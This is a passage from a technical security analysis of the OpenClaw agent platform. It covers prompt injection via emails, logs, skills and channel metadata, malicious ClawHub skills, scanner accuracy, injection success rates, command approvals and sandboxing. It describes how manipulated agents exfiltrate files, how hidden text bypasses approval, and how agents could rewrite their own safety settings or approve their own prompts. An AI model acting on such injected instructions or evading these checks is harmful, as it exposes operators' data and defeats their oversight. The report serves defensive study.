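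The defaults make this harder. The team guide's steps restrict the bot to listed channels, require a mention and keep pairing on for private messages, but they do not change dmScope or the visibility of sessions. A team that followed them on Telegram would have all its members' private messages in one history, and the session tools could search the rest of the gateway. Both defaults are convenient for a person working alone but become risky when a second person is approved. The gateway can detect that approval, so it could then separate private conversations and narrow the session tools, while letting a team that wants everything shared choose that explicitly.

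Even then, anyone in the Slack channel who could get the agent to open Ruth's mailbox could read her mail. She could give the channel a second agent with no access to her mail and only the tools the team needs. If she trusts her colleagues not to attack the gateway itself, the second agent can run on the same gateway, provided she stops it from reading her own agent's sessions. If she doesn't trust them that far, it needs its own gateway.

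## Untrusted text and third-party skills in the model's context

Authentication controls who can give the agent a task, but not what the agent reads while doing it. Everything in the language model's context can influence its next action.

Suppose Ruth asks the agent to find an email from the web host, and the forged maintenance email is in her mailbox. The checks on her account and conversation all pass, as they should. The model first generates a request to search the mailbox. The runtime runs the search and adds the result to the text, so the second call to the model contains both Ruth's request and the sentence in which the forger asks for her accounts folder. If the model follows that sentence, it generates a well-formed request to read the folder, which the agent has permission to do. The request reaches the gateway from Ruth's session, just as it would if she had asked for the folder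 herself.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe this as manipulation above the layer that enforces policy. The code that checks tool calls can examine each call but has no record of why the model made it.

### Where the record of origin disappears

The text for one model call has many authors. OpenClaw's developers wrote the base instructions and tool descriptions, Ruth wrote some of the workspace files, and the agent wrote others. Skills come from their publishers, and a search result may come from anyone who has Ruth's email address. The runtime can tell most of these sources apart when it collects the text.

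Some of that information survives as labels. *Repeat-After-Me*, a study of attacks that use images, describes how OpenClaw puts its own material in the system prompt, the part of the input that models learn to treat as most authoritative, and wraps outside chat messages in warnings. But the model has to interpret these labels like any other text and may give a warning too little weight, whereas ordinary code can refuse every time to act on a field marked "untrusted". Attackers can also imitate the labels. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes text that copies the markers separating a user's message from a tool's output, so that the model may mistake a stranger's words for the user's.

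*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's warnings had an effect, as text-only attacks failed against a simulated OpenClaw agent on Discord. Attacks usually worked when the text was combined with an image that had been adjusted over many trials to push the model towards a tool of the attacker's choice. One such image and one text message later made a real OpenClaw agent download and run a malicious script.

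Other text enters the context with no sign of where it came from. When Suwansathit and colleagues examined the code, the runtime added skills without distinguishing them from the operator's instructions. Saving text to memory can also hide its origin. If the forged email claims that backups must now go to a new address and the agent saves this as a note, the agent will later read the claim from its own file. OpenClaw leaves memory files marked as untrusted out of the context, but this helps only if the email's mark is carried over to the note.

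A tool call contains the tool's name and arguments but no record of which input prompted it. Even if the platform labelled every input's origin perfectly, it would still have to work out which inputs led to the call.

### Data that became instructions

Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how outside text reached the agent through the gateway's logs. The security company was using an OpenClaw agent to fix configuration problems, and the agent read those logs as part of the work. When a WebSocket connection closed before it was complete, the gateway logged two headers that the caller writes, Origin and User-Agent (which names the connecting program). Eye Security found that it could send almost 14,800 characters this way, or roughly 2,500 words of English.

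The gateway recorded the text even though the connection had failed, so the attacker didn't need a password. The attack required only that the attacker could reach the gateway and that an operator later asked the agent to investigate a fault.

In Eye Security's test, the agent flagged the planted text as a possible prompt injection and took no harmful action. The researchers could not reliably make it obey the text, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438* (2026) lists a severity score of only 3.1. *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026) quotes OpenClaw as saying that the impact is limited if nobody feeds the logs to a model. That condition is less reassuring for OpenClaw than for an ordinary server, because reading logs is a normal part of how its agent helps users.

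GitLab's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) attributes the flaw to missing length limits and a failure to neutralise the header text. Version 2026.2.13 fixed it. Eye Security also advised against letting agents read raw logs that contain outside text, advice that would also apply to logs from other programs.

Suwansathit and colleagues list four more paths of this kind. OpenClaw added Slack channel metadata to the system prompt, copied headers from Sentry (an error-monitoring service) into the context, displayed the names of linked resources as if they were the agent's memory, and included parts of file paths. Slack channel metadata includes the channel's description, so someone whose messages the adapter would have blocked might still have been able to put text into the system prompt, the most authoritative part of the model's input, by editing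 that description.

The developers had treated all these fields as data, which would be harmless in most programs because nothing would interpret a channel description as a command. They could fix these paths without losing much, since the agent rarely needs a stranger's header or a channel description in its system prompt, though it does need to read Ruth's email.

### Why skills and plugins have the operator's authority

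A skill is supposed to give the model instructions, while an email is supposed to be information. If Ruth installs a skill for sorting invoices, she wants the model to follow it.

A skill's name, description and instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. The agent loads the full instructions when the description seems useful for the current task, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA.

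*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks in a skill's code from those in its instructions. It gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The skill needs no malicious code, because the agent uploads the file with its ordinary tools. Ruth's invoice skill could contain a similar step.

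OpenClaw gives skills this authority on the assumption that the operator added them and that they reflect her wishes. The first part is usually true, but the second is weaker because Ruth may have chosen the invoice skill from its description without reading the instructions. When Suwansathit and colleagues studied OpenClaw, it also installed skills without checking a signature or a list of file fingerprints, so it could not detect whether someone had altered one.

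Plugins pose a more direct risk because their code runs as part of the platform. Suwansathit and colleagues list a critical flaw in plugin installation that could have let a plugin's files end up outside their intended folder. OpenClaw has since built a shared library, fs-safe, to prevent that kind of mistake. OpenClaw stresses that the library is not a sandbox, so a plugin allowed to run shell commands can still do anything those commands can do.

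A skill called yahoofinance shows how little code an attacker needs. It was advertised on ClawHub as providing stock data, but its instructions listed a separate utility as a prerequisite. Windows users were told to download and run a program, and Mac users to paste a command from a web page into their terminal. The agent passed this on as a normal setup step. The supposed utility was malware, and the skill had no finance functions.

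The victim ran the malware themselves, outside OpenClaw, so the platform's command rules never applied. Because the skill contained only text and links, a scanner had no malicious program to find. The Hacker News quotes the security company Trend Micro on a version that involved the user less, in which the agent fetched the instructions from a website and installed the program if the model followed them. The Hacker News also reports that VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, had labelled the skill benign.

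### Counting malicious skills

On 1 February 2026 Koi Security disclosed ClawHavoc, a campaign in which attackers had uploaded many malicious skills to ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings of their own. Their malware stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for AI services. They needed only an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

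Several groups have counted malicious skills on ClawHub. *ASTELD* (2026) attributes the second count below to the security company Bitdefender, but Koc and colleagues describe it as an update by Koi.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit | 2,857 | 341 (12%) | Koc and colleagues |
| Koi Security or Bitdefender, later | More than 10,700 | At least 824 (about 8%) | *ASTELD* |
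| Antiy, by 5 February 2026 | Total not given | At least 1,184, from 12 accounts | *Towards Secure Agent Skills* |
| Straiker, February 2026 | 3,505 | At least 71 (2%) | The Hacker News |
| ClawHub's automated review, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | Koc and colleagues |

The counts vary partly because attackers publish the same skill many times. One account published 677 of the skills that Antiy found. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 609 delivered malware, mostly in a few large campaigns. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from that collection, which left 193 skills, and confirmed malicious intent in 148 of them.

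Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. An earlier study confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 on public sites, but Yang and colleagues agreed about only 95 of them. They judged the others to be harmless, risky without malicious intent, or impossible to classify. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 cases confirmed by hand, but this count includes copies and leaves out flagged skills that the researchers did not have time to review.

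The fall from 12% to 0.3% does not measure how much safer ClawHub became. The 0.3% figure covers only skills that were public on the day of the count, so it excludes those moderators had already removed. It also depends on the verdicts of an automated reviewer, and Koc and colleagues decline to use it as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. None of these counts shows how many people installed a malicious skill.

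### What scanning catches and misses

ClawHub now checks skills before it lists them, using three scanners described by Koc and colleagues. VirusTotal looks for known malware in the bundled files. A static analyser searches code and text for suspicious patterns, such as commands that download and run a program. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to examine a skill's instructions to the agent and check whether its description discloses them. An automated review, ClawScan, combines the scanners' results with information about the publisher and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

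The verdict applies to one version of a skill, so each update needs a new verdict. ClawHub can block downloads of a malicious or quarantined release, and OpenClaw then refuses to install it from ClawHub. Koc and colleagues also describe a signing step, but it was only a proposal in June 2026. A signature would let an operator check that a skill had not changed since its publisher or ClawHub signed it, but not that its instructions were harmless.

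The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawScan judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. About a quarter of the malicious verdicts had no scanner warning and rested on other evidence, such as the skill's origin. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry should not rely on any single scanner.

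Their data cannot show how many malicious skills the whole system missed, because the labels come from that system. Yang and colleagues tested scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Earlier researchers had constructed most of the malicious ones, and 243 came from public registries. ClawHub's own rule-based engine blocked no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. SkillSpector caught between 69% and 94% of the malicious skills, depending on which language model it used, and blocked between 7% and 22% of the harmless ones. Cisco's skill-scanner, which ClawHub does not use, was the most accurate scanner in use at any skill registry. It missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones.

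Most of the attacks that ClawHub's engine missed either involved behaviour it had no rule for or were written in ordinary language. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which also scans skills for ClawHub, often detected a threat but then classified it as harmless or out of scope. False alarms often came from treating any use of a credential as theft. For example, a scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued it, which is the normal way to authenticate.

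Even a small false-alarm rate is a problem when most skills are harmless. The best scanner in the test overall, a community tool called skill-vetter, caught 93% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. Suppose those rates held for ClawHub's 67,453 skills and that 206 of them were malicious. The scanner would correctly flag about

206 × 0.93 ≈ 192

and wrongly flag about

67,247 × 0.063 ≈ 4,237.

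Only about one warning in 23 would concern a malicious skill. ClawHub's actual review labelled 37.8% of skills suspicious, including a television remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill's page did not properly disclose some of the ways it accepted commands. The label means the user should review the skill before trusting it, which is a lot to ask for more than a third of the catalogue.

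Some attacks fall outside the scan. A skill can send the agent to a web page that changes after the review. One attacker left comments on the pages of legitimate skills, telling Mac users to run a command if the skill didn't work. Skills and plugins can also come from GitHub, a private registry or a file that someone sends. OpenClaw wants to scan plugins from outside ClawHub but has not decided how.

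### How often injection succeeds

The strongest models now resist most injection attempts. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model safety in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Open-weight models, which people can run on their own hardware, did much worse. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time. An operator who switches to such a model to keep email from an outside provider may make the agent much easier to hijack.

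Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents were calling tools, writing code or operating a computer. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes attackers' aims in the recurring competition, including leaking private data, destroying files and making unwanted payments. NIST, the US standards agency, found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

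A rate per attempt looks lower than a rate over 15 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts were independent, an attack with a 0.5% success rate per attempt would have about a 7% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one attack may resist similar ones, but per-attempt rates still can't be compared directly with rates over several attempts.

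Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark that, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), contains 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is low for one target, but an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 similar agents might hijack about 20.

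In a separate browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. These safeguards are features of Anthropic's own products, so an operator whose gateway only calls the model should not expect the same result. Even for those products, zero successes in 129 independent trials would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

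Rates measured inside OpenClaw have been much higher. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested whether automated attacks could plant lasting malicious instructions, with 30 cases for each kind of file. Attacks through skills succeeded in 23% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 40% with GPT-5.4, 50% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the main memory file, the rates ranged from 53% to 73%. The difference suggests that a good result on hostile emails may not carry over to hostile skills. It does not show that OpenClaw makes a given model more vulnerable, because these models are older than the best ones in Gray Swan's tracker and the attacks targeted files that the agent normally trusts.

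The number of attacks a developer has tested is a poor guide to safety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model to resist attacks, each using a different automated tool's output. One tool had produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The copy trained on the larger set was easier to hijack, failing on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think this was partly because the tools kept rewording the same few tricks. Companies also test different things. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

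### Whether prompt injection alone is a vulnerability

OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, authentication or a sandbox. Suppose the forged email makes the agent send Ruth's accounts folder to the forger. OpenClaw would not treat this as a vulnerability if the agent already had permission to read the folder and send email, but it would if the email made the agent run a command that Ruth's settings prohibited.

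The rule follows from OpenClaw's advice to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model. If the developers already assume this, they learn nothing new from another example. They may also have nothing to repair, since other companies make the models and an email that manipulates one model may fail against another. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If every successful injection counted as a flaw in the platform, any agent that reads email would have a permanent vulnerability, and reports of broken checks would be harder to find among the other reports.

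The objection to the rule is that an attacker can only bypass a check that exists. OpenClaw does not check whether an email from a stranger justifies sending out a private folder, so an attacker who forges one has nothing to bypass. Under the rule, a missing check gets less attention than a faulty one, although it may do more harm. Suwansathit and colleagues similarly note that after an injection, a model may call a tool that policy would otherwise have denied, without the policy ever being applied.

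Elad Meged of Novee Security found this problem in coding agents from three large AI companies. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he describes an agent that read an outsider's bug report and got approval for a command because the command looked safe. The agent then posted the output publicly, which was the default. Neither decision was wrong by itself, but together they leaked secrets. Meged argues that the injection only delivered the attack and that the vulnerability was in how the software made and combined trust decisions.

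The companies responded differently than OpenClaw's rule might suggest. Anthropic paid Meged for findings over several rounds, and Google published an advisory with the maximum severity of 10.0. Google's case would probably qualify under OpenClaw's rule too, because the software failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set. The combination of two permitted steps is harder to fit into the rule.

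OpenClaw has also not applied the rule strictly. It published advisories for the log and Slack metadata flaws, although neither attack had to bypass a policy set by the operator. In both cases, the code put outside text where it didn't need to be, and the developers could fix that regardless of what the model did with the text. The same reasoning could apply to a missing check on outgoing files, as long as the report identified the missing check and not just a successful prompt injection by email. The current rule is a reasonable way to sort reports, but it leaves no obvious place in the advisory record for this larger design problem.

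An up-to-date gateway with no open advisories can still act on a forged email. Microsoft, quoted by The Hacker News, advises treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and running it only on an isolated machine with dedicated accounts and non-sensitive data. Ruth cannot follow that advice fully because she wants the agent to read her real email.

She can still reduce what an attacker can reach through one email. A separate agent could read her mail without access to the shell, the accounts folder or the ability to send messages, although she would then have to start the backup herself. She should choose a model partly for its resistance to injection, read a skill's instructions before installing it, and refuse any skill whose instructions include running an installer from an unfamiliar site. If she keeps everything in one agent, she has to rely on command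 approvals and sandboxing to limit the damage when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

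## Approving commands and confining them

A tool call caused by a forged email looks the same as one Ruth wanted. Five controls can stop the call or limit its effects, but an OpenClaw operator has to turn most of them on.

| Control | Who sets it | What it inspects | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool policy | The operator, in the gateway's configuration | The tool's name and, optionally, who is asking | A profile called "coding" on new local installations |
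| Command allowlist | The operator, in the configuration and on the computer that runs the command | The program and, optionally, its arguments | Not required |
| Human approval | The operator, in the same two places | The command, as a person reads it | Off |
| Sandbox | The operator, for all agents, one agent or a named role | Nothing in advance; it limits what a running command can reach | Off |
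| Network filter | The operator, who has to supply a separate proxy | The destination of each connection | None |

With these defaults, a shell command from the model runs on Ruth's home computer under the gateway's account, without an approval prompt or a container. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX" (user experience) for a single trusted operator and does not accept it as a vulnerability.

Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish limits on what an agent can access from rules about when it must ask for approval. The operating system can enforce access limits even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing, while approval rules depend on someone giving the right answer.

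### Tool policy and command rules

OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes five layers of tool policy: a base profile, a profile for the model provider, the operator's allow and deny lists, similar lists for the provider, and lists that apply only inside a sandbox. If any layer denies a tool, the others cannot restore it.

According to OpenClaw's *Tool policy*, an operator can also restrict tools by sender, using the identity that the channel adapter supplies. Ruth could deny Dana the shell this way, but this would not help against the forged email, because the agent reads it on Ruth's behalf.

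The policy checks a tool's name, not what the tool does. If Ruth denies the tools that write files but leaves the shell available, the agent can still change files with a shell command. She would have to deny the shell as well, or use a sandbox that makes the files read-only.

The number of layers is itself a problem. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, IBM Research, 2026) reviewed OpenClaw's design as of February 2026 and found that allowlists were its main defence and that their rules of precedence were hard to follow. An audit can detect a setting that is dangerous in general, but it cannot detect that a valid policy differs from what the operator intended. OpenClaw's commands for printing the policy in force help an operator who already suspects a mistake.

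Shell commands have further rules of their own. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* defines five settings:

| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| deny | Refused | Refused |
| allowlist | Runs | Refused |
| ask | Runs | Waits for a person |
| auto | Runs | Goes to a reviewer model, and to a person if the reviewer is unsure |
| full (the default) | Runs | Runs |

The computer that runs the command keeps its own record of these rules, and the stricter of the two policies normally applies. Ruth's laptop can therefore refuse a command that the gateway permits. However, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* notes that a session with full permission can skip the record on the gateway's own computer.

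If nobody answers an approval prompt, OpenClaw now refuses the command unless the operator has chosen otherwise. A May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed allowing the command as the default. If an operator turned on prompts then and did not change that default, OpenClaw could apparently have run commands that nobody had approved.

These modes cover only shell commands. If the forged email makes the agent open Ruth's accounts folder with the file-reading tool and send it with a mail tool, the command rules never apply. Other parts of the platform can also request approval, but the component that sends the email has to make the request itself. That request can show how many people will receive the email and whether they are outside the organisation.

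### Why the text of a command is a poor guide

What a command does depends on more than its text. The program's name may refer to a different file than the operator expects. The program may start other programs or run a script whose contents do not appear in the command. The shell also replaces parts of the text before running anything.

The first of these problems affected OpenClaw's Mac software (GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p in OSV). If the operator had listed a program by name alone, another program with the same name in the current folder could run without approval.

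The IBM team found a more serious case in 2025, when it tested a proprietary assistant that diagnoses bugs reported on GitHub and proposes repairs. The assistant's terminal tool accepted only commands from a fixed list. Its developers had built the list from commands the assistant often used in benchmark tests, minus those they thought dangerous. They had also banned certain options and the symbols that redirect output. But two common utilities on the list had lesser-known features that could start any program, so someone who could only file a bug report could run arbitrary code on the company's servers.

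The developers knew of the danger, since they had banned one such feature in one of the utilities. But a list of forbidden options is complete only if its author knows every feature of every permitted program, and an attacker can exploit a single omission.

OpenClaw's maintainers accept that matching strings is not enough. The platform now parses common shell wrappers, in which one command contains another as text, and also applies the allowlist to the inner commands. The approval prompt can highlight the programs in those inner commands. OpenClaw refuses forms of PowerShell, the Windows command language, that it cannot parse.

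Parsing a command does not reveal what the program will do, so OpenClaw also ties each approval to particular files. When a command needs approval, the gateway records which file each program name refers to, and adds a fingerprint of the contents if the file can be changed. It checks again just before launch and refuses to run the command if anything differs. For a script, the gateway tries to identify the one local file that the command will execute, and does not offer approval if it cannot. OpenClaw describes this as a best effort, because a script can load other files that the gateway does not check.

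A separate setting, off by default, requires review when a command contains program code as text. Another setting, if the operator turns it on, makes a node permit every program that an installed skill refers to. This saves Ruth from listing the programs herself, but it lets the author of a skill add to her allowlist.

### Why people stop reading prompts

OpenClaw reports that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes users switch to "YOLO mode", the maintainers' name for running commands without approval. Suppose Ruth's agent asks about 300 commands in a day and she needs ten seconds to understand each one. Reading them properly would take

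300 × 10 seconds = 50 minutes.

Nearly all of those commands would be harmless, so Ruth could almost always approve them unread without harm. She would gradually get into the habit, and the one harmful command would appear in the same kind of approval box as the others.

She can reduce the number of prompts by allowing a command permanently. Since version 2026.8.1, that permission has covered only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. For a scheduled job on the gateway's computer, OpenClaw instead creates a grant for that job and that exact command, which lapses if anyone changes the job's definition. Broader permissions would reduce prompts further, but an attacker could do more with them.

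The IBM test showed another way approval can fail. A developer started the GitHub assistant by attaching a tag to a bug report, and the assistant's makers regarded that tag as consent to everything it then did. GitHub's formatting allows invisible text in a report, and the IBM team used it to hide instructions. The developer therefore approved a report that looked harmless, but the assistant also read the hidden instructions. When an attack failed, the assistant posted detailed comments that an attacker could use to refine the attack in their own repository.

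Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval is "not a reliable security boundary". Their test supports this most directly for approval given in advance, when the user can judge only by the visible part of the input. A user who is shown the exact command is harder to deceive in this way, because hidden text in an email does not hide the command it produces. The objection to showing each command is that users tire of the prompts, though the evidence for this is the maintainers' experience, not an experiment. OpenClaw's position is close to IBM's. It describes approvals as guardrails that reduce accidental execution, and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts where the operator needs a strong boundary. Docker makes the same distinction for its agent software, whose strictest unattended mode refuses everything it does not classify as safe but is still "not a security boundary".

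### Asking a second model

A fixed list cannot account for whether a command fits the current task. The maintainers think the useful question is "did I want this to happen?" and are experimenting with "contextual approval", which would prompt the user less often and only when the answer matters.

According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, the auto mode now available runs commands on the allowlist immediately and has a second model review the rest. The reviewer receives the command and its arguments, the folder, the names of the environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts), the host and the parser's findings. At first it could only approve a single low-risk execution or pass the decision to a person. Now it can also approve a medium-risk command, or refuse a command and tell the agent why. After three refusals in a row on the gateway, a person has to decide.

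The reviewer can be a different model from the one that runs the agent. Ruth could use a local model for ordinary work and pay for a stronger one to review commands. Local models are often easier to hijack, but a successful attack would then usually have to get past both models. OpenClaw instructs the reviewer to treat everything in the command as untrusted. If the reviewer detects instructions aimed at it in the command, OpenClaw refers the decision to a person, but the reviewer may miss them.

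A larger limitation is that the reviewer's listed inputs do not include Ruth's request. A command that uploads a folder would look the same whether she or the forger had asked for it. The reviewer can recognise a command that is dangerous in most circumstances, but has little basis for deciding whether Ruth wanted this one. Giving it the conversation would help, though the conversation may also contain the attacker's text.

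Neither the announcement nor the current documentation gives figures for how many prompts the reviewer spares users or how many harmful commands it approves. The design is plausible, and OpenAI already used a similar reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI also lists automatic review among its protections for persistent agents, alongside sandboxing, agent identities and monitoring.

In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* presented auto mode to coding users under the heading "Recommended default", but OpenClaw still ships with full as the default setting.

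### Rules that the agent can rewrite

All these controls depend on settings, and an OpenClaw agent can help its operator change settings. Ruth might ask it to switch to a cheaper model or to answer in a group only when someone mentions it. The agent makes such changes through a gateway tool that it can use only when handling the owner's requests. But a forged email can influence the model during one of those requests, so OpenClaw also has to limit which settings the tool can change.

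It originally did this with a denylist of protected settings that the developers maintained by hand:

settings the agent can change = all settings − protected settings.

As OpenClaw grew, its developers added settings without always adding the sensitive ones to the list, so the model could change those they left out. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026; GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr), these included settings that control command execution, network and proxy behaviour, credential forwarding, and the operator's own policies. A manipulated model could have weakened one of these settings, and the change would have survived a restart.

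Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist:

settings the agent can change = permitted settings.

The agent can change only a few settings, which concern prompts, models and mentions in group chats. If a developer now forgets to classify a new setting, the agent cannot change it, so the mistake causes an inconvenience instead of a vulnerability.

OpenClaw rated the flaw high severity even though only the owner could reach the tool, because its security model does not treat the AI model as trusted. The case also fits its rule on prompt injection, because the attack got past an existing check.

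The repair protects only one route to the settings. An agent with an unrestricted shell can usually edit the configuration and OpenClaw's program files through the account it runs under. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an agent following an injected instruction could in theory use this access to disable the security features one by one. They regard this as a consequence of letting an agent act as the user, not as a bug that a patch could fix. If the account can become administrator without a password, the agent could also change the users' passwords.

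An agent that can control the screen might also answer its own approval prompts. On a Mac, OpenClaw keeps its approval windows out of the screenshots the agent takes and blocks the agent's mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. These measures do not cover browser automation or other automation software on the same machine. OpenClaw therefore advises against combining approval prompts with unrestricted control of the computer when the operator does not trust the model.

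### Running tools in a container

A sandbox confines a command without anyone having to predict what the command will do. OpenClaw's *Configuration* lists sandboxing as off by default, and it is still off by default in the documentation from late November 2026. ClawBeat's summary of The Register's report on version 2.0 also describes a new sandbox for untrusted code that is disabled by default. The default does not apply to people whose assigned role requires a sandbox, and OpenClaw does not run their commands if it cannot create one.

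Once an operator turns sandboxing on, the remaining defaults are strict. Commands and file tools run in a Docker container, while the gateway stays outside it. The container has no network access, cannot change its own system files and has none of the special privileges that Linux can grant. Its workspace is separate and empty, so a command that searches for Ruth's accounts folder finds nothing.

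The setting has an intermediate value, "non-main", which sandboxes every conversation except each agent's main one. Ruth might choose it to keep her own requests unrestricted while confining those from groups. However, all private messages, including Omar's, join the main conversation by default, so his requests would also run outside the sandbox. To confine them, she would have to either separate private conversations or sandbox everything. An agent's sandboxed conversations also share a container by default, so files from one conversation could be visible in another.

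It is easy to see why the sandbox is off. In the default container, Ruth's agent could not download anything, install a program or open her documents. The default list of sandboxed tools also excludes the one that controls nodes, which would get in the way of the backup on her laptop. Every exception she makes to restore these abilities weakens the confinement:

- She can give the container a folder from her computer. OpenClaw makes the folder writable unless she specifies otherwise. It refuses system folders and common locations for keys, and resolves links in the path before it decides.
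- She can give the container network access, which also lets a manipulated agent send files out.
- She can permit "elevated" commands, which run outside the sandbox altogether.

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says that even an intact sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

Both products in the IBM tests ran their agents' code in containers, but the details of the confinement mattered. From inside the GitHub assistant's container, the testers could connect to an outside server and reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from one of its own trusted services.

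The other product let users build chatbots and add tools written in Python. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before deploying a bot. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe and then ran it. The testers could also bypass the model and run code through a debugging page. Inside the container they found security certificates and the addresses of internal services. They also found files left from earlier sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

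The tests covered only two products, which IBM does not name, and predate the current generation of agents. They are still good evidence that formal internal review does not by itself prevent such errors. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted and limiting outgoing connections to approved destinations. They also suggest that researchers supply ready-made sandboxes, because most developers and users lack the expertise to build one.

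### The gap between checking and using

Suppose the agent, working inside a sandbox, asks to write to notes.txt. OpenClaw checks that the file is in the permitted folder and then opens it. If another program replaces notes.txt with a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) between the check and the opening, the write follows the link and can land outside the permitted folder. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

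In May 2026 the security company Cyera published four OpenClaw flaws that an attacker could combine, two of them of exactly this kind. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gives the following scores:

| Flaw | What OpenClaw checked | What went wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | The path of a file to write | The path could lead outside the sandbox by the time of the write | 9.6 |
| CVE-2026-44115 | The text of a command | The shell later replaced variable names with their values, including secrets | 8.8 |
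| CVE-2026-44118 | A field stating that the caller was the owner | The caller filled in the field, and OpenClaw did not compare it with the authenticated session | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-44113 | The path of a file to read | The path could lead outside the sandbox by the time of the read | 7.7 |

In Cyera's scenario, a malicious plugin or an injected instruction gets code running inside the sandbox. That code reads files and secrets it should not have access to, gains the owner's powers over the gateway, and then writes outside the sandbox so that the attacker keeps control.

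The command flaw resembles the two file flaws because OpenClaw approved one text and the shell acted on another. The ownership flaw repeats the mistake behind the self-declared scopes.

According to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*, the flaws affected OpenShell, one of OpenClaw's sandboxing options, and the local interface for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models), and were fixed in version 2026.4.22. The file flaws, and the score of 9.6, therefore applied to operators who had turned on sandboxing and chosen OpenShell instead of Docker. A default installation had no sandbox, so an attacker who could run commands there could already read and write the operator's files.

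The general fix is to make the check and the use a single operation, for instance by opening the file first and then checking the file that is open. Checking a second time just before use, as OpenClaw does with approved programs, shortens the gap between check and use but doesn't remove it.

OpenClaw's fs-safe library lets a plugin write in its own workspace but blocks paths that lead outside it. Plugins don't have to use the library, but the maintainers want those that don't to get a lower trust rating. The maintainers have also reduced the number of file operations that need checking. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that conversation records are now in a database, so the gateway no longer opens a separate file for each one.

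### Filtering outgoing connections

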